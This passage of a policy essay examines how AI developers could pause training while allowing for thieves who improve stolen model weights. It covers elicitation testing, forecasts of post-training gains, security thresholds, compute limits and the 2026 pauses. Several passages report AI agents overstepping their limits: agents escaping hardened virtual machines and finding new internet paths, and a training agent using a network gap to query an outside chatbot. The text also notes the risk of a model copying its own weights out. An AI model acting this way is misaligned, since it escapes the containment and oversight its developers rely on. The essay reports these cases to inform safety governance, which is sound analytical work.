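Very long tasks are also hard to test. Brown imagines agents that work for months, and says the only way to know for sure what one can do after a month is to run it for a month. But he also sees expensive tests as a preview of what will later be affordable, because an ability that costs $1 million to get today might cost $100 next year. This forecast is probably too pessimistic for stolen weights, because the cost of running an old model falls much more slowly than that.

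Testers often look for a plateau, the point where extra spending stops raising the score. According to METR (2026), the score at a plateau provides most of the information needed if the plateau comes early, but is less useful when scores keep rising at high levels of spending. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers thought the models of the time were far too weak for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and expected scores to level off soon. As they collected more data, it became increasingly clear that the scores did not level off.

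An apparent plateau in performance may come from how testers use tokens. On RE-Bench, a single long attempt usually leveled off, but results kept improving when the same model made many separate attempts and kept the best one, which a simple scaffold can arrange. A plateau found with one scaffold is therefore the limit of that model and scaffold together.

Models can also stop before their time runs out. On PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to fine-tune a small model, joelbkr notes that some agents stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Joelbkr attributes much of the problem to the cost of tokens, since test developers often can't afford to let every model run to its limit.

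AISI is trying to find a "minimum informative budget" of tokens for its tests. Its testers raise the budget and look for the point where more tokens no longer help the model solve harder tasks. Below that point, they can't tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

The time a task would take a person gives a rough idea of how large that budget must be. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task took 3 million tokens, a 40-hour task should take between about 40 million and 120 million. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and AISI hasn't tested the trend in biology.

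Some tests now require hundreds of millions of tokens, so AISI has also looked for ways to avoid wasted runs. *Optimal stopping* describes software that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, including mathematics and science questions, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It saves less when a model appears to succeed less than 1% of the time, because it then requires more data. In tests for dangerous abilities, the tester may be looking for just one such rare success.

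It remains an open question whether testers can predict expensive results from cheap runs. AISI is developing methods to do so.

### Choosing whose gains to count

Goemans and colleagues describe a standard based on what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time. This standard makes the developer's task more manageable because it fixes both the thief and h in the formula. A developer could calculate one margin for a criminal group with $150,000 and a year, and another for an intelligence service with $10 million and five years.

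A company can imitate the criminal group fairly easily by spending $150,000 on testing and hiring good hackers. An intelligence service is much harder to imitate because it has secret exploits and research. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities, who could build tests that use such material, but they add that the results would be hard to generalise because each secret collection is different. For example, an American agency could show a company what the agency's exploits add to a model, but it could only guess what China's would add.

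Goemans and colleagues also suggest that developers keep following public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers after testing, and retest their models when someone finds a better method. This could warn a developer that the weights it stores have become more dangerous and need better protection, but it would do nothing about a copy that someone had already stolen.

### Forecasting techniques that nobody has invented

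The hardest part of G(h) to estimate is the gain from methods that don't exist yet. SaferAI tried to estimate this gain in March 2024, with stolen and leaked models specifically in mind. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, took published compute-equivalent gains for about twenty techniques, many of them from Davidson and colleagues' survey, looked at how the total had grown since 2020, and concluded that new techniques had been adding about one order of magnitude a year.

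To get a total, they had to decide how well the techniques combine. They sorted them into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. If C₀ is the gain from the best group and C₄ the gain from the weakest, their formula is

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

M sets how fully the groups' gains multiply together, from 0, where only the best group counts, to 1, where they multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, mostly by judgment. With that value, their latest figures for the five groups (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16) give a total of about 45,000. Changing M to 0.3 cuts the total to about 1,200, and changing it to 0.8 raises it to 2.4 million.

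The table shows what their range would mean for a developer whose stolen model stays useful for two years. The range replaces both gains in the worked example, because many of the techniques already use extra inference. The last column again assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year.

| M | Orders of magnitude a year | Gain over two years | How much earlier the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
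| 0.3 | 0.6 | 16 times | 15 months |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 40 times | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 100 times | 25 months |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1,600 times | 40 months |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four values of M defensible, so the length of the margin depends heavily on M, which nobody had measured. They found one case where two techniques had been tried together, on questions that require several facts. One scaffold gave a factor of about 400 by itself and another about 4. Together they gave about 1,850, more than the 1,600 that full multiplication would give, although Lifland and colleagues had expected the gains to overlap. This is only one case, and some of the comparisons of scaffolds and teams described earlier found that extra parts added nothing or did harm.

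They also doubted their own measure. Where extra training compute does little for a skill, almost any technique will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. There must also be a limit to how far any one model can be improved. They thought it practically impossible to improve GPT-2 enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which puts its possible gain on that task below 10,000. Their formula gives 45,000, which suggests that it overstates what a thief could do with a single old model. They cautioned against taking the yearly figure too seriously and recommended experiments that measure dangerous abilities directly, with the base model held fixed.

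A steady yearly trend can also miss a sudden jump. The trend data ended in 2023, before reasoning training, and probably would not have led anyone to expect DeepSeek's leap in mathematics. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even as their overall scores rose. If a threshold depends on a few particular tasks, the overall trend may be a poor guide to when a model will cross it.

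Goemans and colleagues conclude that it is currently difficult to rely heavily on forecasts in safety decisions. A developer could respond to this uncertainty by choosing a very large margin, but at the top of SaferAI's range, it would give up more than three years of progress to protect against improvements that might never come. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and the same would be true of many of the models that such a margin allowed. If its competitors kept going, the developer would also soon be guarding a model weaker than the free ones.

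The developer needs a much smaller margin if it can rule out the best-equipped thieves. In the worked example, 1.4 of the 2.4 orders of magnitude came from assuming the thief could spend 100 times as much on each task as the testers. If the thief could spend only as much as the testers, the developer would have to stop about one year early instead of two and a half.

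## What follows for when to pause and which weights to guard

Even if a developer pauses training early, a thief may be able to push the model over a danger threshold. That isn't a reason to train for longer, because the same thief, using the same methods, would probably get even more capability from a stronger model.

### The same theft after each kind of pause

In the invented example with a threshold of 70, Model A scored 66 in its developer's tests. A lone criminal got a score four points lower than that, and a criminal group got one nine points higher. Suppose the developer had instead kept training and paused at a score of 76, and each thief changed the score by the same number of points as before.

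| | Nobody steals the weights | A thief steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early pause (score 66) | No model is over the threshold | The criminal group reaches 75, the lone criminal only 62 |
| Late pause (score 76) | The developer has a dangerous model to guard | The criminal group reaches 85, the lone criminal 72 |

After the early pause, only the better-equipped thief ends up with a dangerous model. After the late one, both do.

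In practice, the same improvement raises some models' scores more than others'. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the tasks were within its ability. The gap between a weak stolen model and a strong one may therefore narrow on easier tasks, but danger thresholds mostly involve hard ones.

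A late pause would be safer only if it made theft less likely or if the stronger model did enough good to outweigh the extra danger.

### When a late pause could be safer

A dangerous model may get better security. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra because the model "may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI also applied them to other cyber-related work, but a model without such abilities might not have received the same safeguards.

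Let q be the chance of a theft during the pause, and D the damage the thief would do. An early pause is safer if

q_early × D_early < q_late × D_late.

Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of getting past ordinary security and a 5% chance of getting past the strictest kind. The late pause is then better unless the stronger model would do more than four times as much damage as the weaker one. That ratio could be far higher than four for a lone criminal who can't make the weaker model dangerous. It might be close to one for an intelligence service that could push either model well past the threshold.

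But the developer could give the weaker model the strictest security too. Each model would then have a 5% chance of being stolen, and pausing early would again be safer. A more dangerous model would also attract more skilled thieves, so the same security might stop fewer of them.

A stronger model may also be harder to contain while it is running. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that when the company told its own AI agents to attack its defences, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A model that can do this might be able to copy weights out of the company, even without a human thief.

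The other possible advantage of a late pause is that defenders could use the stronger model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have similar abilities. This is a serious argument in cybersecurity, but defenders can use the model only if the developer keeps it running, which exposes the weights to more people and machines than offline storage would.

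The argument also depends on what other developers do. If they keep training, attackers will eventually get similar models anyway, and defenders need a head start. If everyone stops, the stored model could become the main source of the attacks defenders would be preparing for.

Anthropic warns in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A thief could then steal a model from one of those developers instead. This is a reason to doubt the value of a unilateral pause, but it applies to late pauses as well as early ones.

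### Security duties that start at a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires covered systems that cross its High capability threshold to have "appropriate security controls as they are developed".

A model just short of High doesn't trigger this requirement, but it would still have some protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, has a separate entry for "unreleased model weights". The entry lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access, without tying them to any level of danger. If OpenAI paused early, the weights would therefore have ordinary corporate security, but not necessarily the controls that the company considers suitable for a dangerous model.

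Anthropic recommends stronger security for more capable models. When a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights". When it can stand in for world-leading specialists in designing new weapons, or automate AI research, developers will probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". SL4, the fourth of RAND's security levels, is meant to stop standard operations by leading cyber powers.

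Anthropic would count AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seemed to have doubled the pace of progress. A model that could replace most of them, but not all, would fall short of the first test. If it also fell short of the second test and the threshold for new weapons, a developer could pause with it and follow the recommendations while guarding it only against opportunistic thieves. But a rival state would find such a model very useful and would have the engineers to improve it.

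Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee SL4 either, since SL4 is only a recommendation. In its own plan, Anthropic promises that protections for new weapons will be at least as strong as those it already uses for known ones. For automated research, it promises ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic does say it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" below the one for automated research, with less demanding requirements, which would narrow the gap.

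The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*. Article 55 then requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This avoids much of the problem with the company frameworks, because the rule covers a large model even if it scored below every danger threshold.

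The word "adequate" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, though. Ansari also points out that the Act's threshold doesn't count inference compute, so a smaller model could gain dangerous abilities by using a lot of it without getting any closer to the threshold. He cites an analysis that the Act covers most AI systems that companies use only internally, but it is less clear how the duty would apply to a model that went straight from training into storage.

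### Guarding weights below the line

The simplest remedy is to protect a model near a threshold as if it had already crossed it. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has done something similar, treating models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This covers uncertainty about what a model can do now, but to cover theft, the company would also have to consider what someone else could make the model do later.

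Strict security is expensive for a model in daily use. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A model in storage should cost much less to protect, because it produces no output to monitor. The developer could encrypt one copy, keep it on a machine with no network connection and destroy the rest.

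The larger drawback is that researchers couldn't easily study the model, and during a pause they would most want to study models just short of the dangerous level. The developer could let a small team work on a few isolated machines, but every person and machine with access adds another way for the weights to be stolen.

A developer should lower its security threshold by an estimate of how much thieves could improve a stolen model, as with a safety margin. If the threshold moves from 70 to 60, somebody could still steal a model that scored 59, but the margin is meant to allow for the improvements they could make to it. The threshold need not fall below the level of the best open-weight model, because strict security no longer achieves much once that model is as good as the stored one and responds as well to further work.

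Better security might also encourage a race, since a country has more to gain from being first if it expects to keep its weights from being stolen. This is plausible, but it is a weak reason to leave weights exposed during a pause, when the developer has already decided to stop.

An international pause that bans large training runs would give its members more reason to steal model weights, because theft would be one of the few ways left to get a better model. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but says that companies and countries inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". That could work during a pause if inspectors made sure that no member could use a stolen model in forbidden ways.

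### Retesting during the pause

A stored model's potential capabilities can grow while its weights stay the same, so the developer needs to keep testing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. No update is necessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if OpenAI expects to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model about as safe as before or safer.

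A better way of using a stored model should count as a change, even if the file itself is the same, because OpenAI regards any one test result as a lower bound. OpenAI's framework applies mainly to models it has released, along with some it uses internally, so a model that went straight into storage might not get the six-monthly check.

Retesting carries some risk because testers have to take the weights out of storage and load them onto working chips. A thorough test also includes fine-tuning, which produces a stronger model that testers must guard until they delete it. A less risky approach is to try each new method first on an open-weight model of roughly similar ability, and bring out the stored model only when the method produces a large gain. This could miss methods that work only on stronger models.

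If a retest puts the model over the threshold, the early pause now counts as late, even though the developer has trained nothing new. Someone may already have stolen a copy by then, so retesting works best as a check on whether existing security is enough.

### Restricting further training as well as new models

A pause that stops only new models leaves people free to improve old ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, begins to address this by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement could stop a developer from accidentally training past a threshold, but a thief would ignore it.

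The international agreement proposed by MIRI's Technical Governance Team goes further and sets three limits, which Ruiloba Portilla describes in his study of inference. The costs below assume that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Limit in operations | What happens above it | Cost of reaching it on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training needs declaration, approval and oversight | About $21,000 |
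| 10^23 | A ban on post-training | About $210,000 |
| 10^24 | A ban on all training | About $2.1 million |

The limit on post-training matters most for stolen weights, because a thief starts with a finished model. OpenAI imagined an attacker spending a million dollars on further training for gpt-oss, which would buy nearly five times as much training as the limit allows.

DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero would probably have fit within the limit. Its base model uses about 37 billion weights for each token. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight and training on it takes another six. For the maximum of 210 billion tokens that DeepSeek could have generated, this comes to

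8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 6 × 10^22 operations.

That is below 10^23, and the true figure was lower, because many attempts must have ended before the token limit. By the same rule, pre-training the base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would have prohibited it. But if the base model had existed before the agreement began, the training that raised its mathematics score from 16% to 78% could have gone ahead with official approval. Preventing another jump like that would require a lower limit or officials willing to refuse approval. Inspectors would also have to add up successive runs on the same weights, or a developer could stay under the limit by splitting one run into several.

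A thief wouldn't ask for approval before fine-tuning a stolen model. Fine-tuning every weight of a model as large as Kimi K3 takes roughly 560 chips, which could complete a run of 10^23 operations in about five days. Inspectors might catch the run if they monitored most large clusters, but a state could hide it among its legitimate work. The limits would also hinder useful post-training, including training meant to make a model safer or better at fixing software.

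All three limits apply to training, so they don't restrict how much compute people may use to run a model. By Ruiloba Portilla's conversion, using 100 times the usual inference compute improves a model about as much as using 25 times the training compute. To keep models at the level of a 10^24 FLOP training run even with that much inference, an agreement would have to lower its training limit to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. He thinks training limits are still worth having, but he wants them to allow for what inference can add.

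Somebody could also use inference to produce training data, so that a model learns from the results of its own long searches, as AlphaGo Zero did. The training might fit easily under a limit of 10^23 operations even if the search took a hundred times more, so the limit might not catch it unless inspectors counted the search too. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't tell from public data whether companies already train models in repeated cycles of this kind, but he found that the cost of running one set of benchmarks had been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the method cheaper.

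Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern inference, including monitoring it and checking which model a company is really running. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already used commercially. None works adequately against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, but controls run by a cloud provider can survive it. Rules on inference might therefore help catch a criminal who rents chips from a careful provider, but they would do little to stop a government with its own data centre.

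### How the pauses and plans of 2026 treat existing models

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because of an escape, not a theft. It was the company's second pause in about two months, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an agent in training found a gap in the network's settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

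The halt barely affected models already in use. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also decided to abandon the halted training run and start a new one. An abandoned run can leave partly trained weights, which a developer has to delete or guard like any others.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the safeguards that followed and describes the company's approach as a combination of alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures deal mainly with models that misbehave and customers who misuse them. As a side benefit, cutting the training machines off from the internet should make it harder for an outsider to copy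 weights from them. OpenAI deals with theft more directly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It did not make the halt depend on whether its stored models were safe from theft.

Amodei's November plan has five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human help), and a slower pace at the frontier. None is specifically about protecting weights. A mandatory risk assessment could include theft, as Anthropic's own policy recommends, but the law would have to require this explicitly and cover models in storage as well as those on sale.

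The speed limits make this more important. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The stronger model already exists during the wait, so this short pause comes late if the model is over a danger threshold and early if it isn't. In either case, someone who stole the weights could use them for AI research immediately, while the developer was still waiting.

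The plan is an early outline, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it has been poorly received outside Anthropic. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Lawmakers who take up the plan could add a duty to guard finished models during the wait, regardless of their last test scores.
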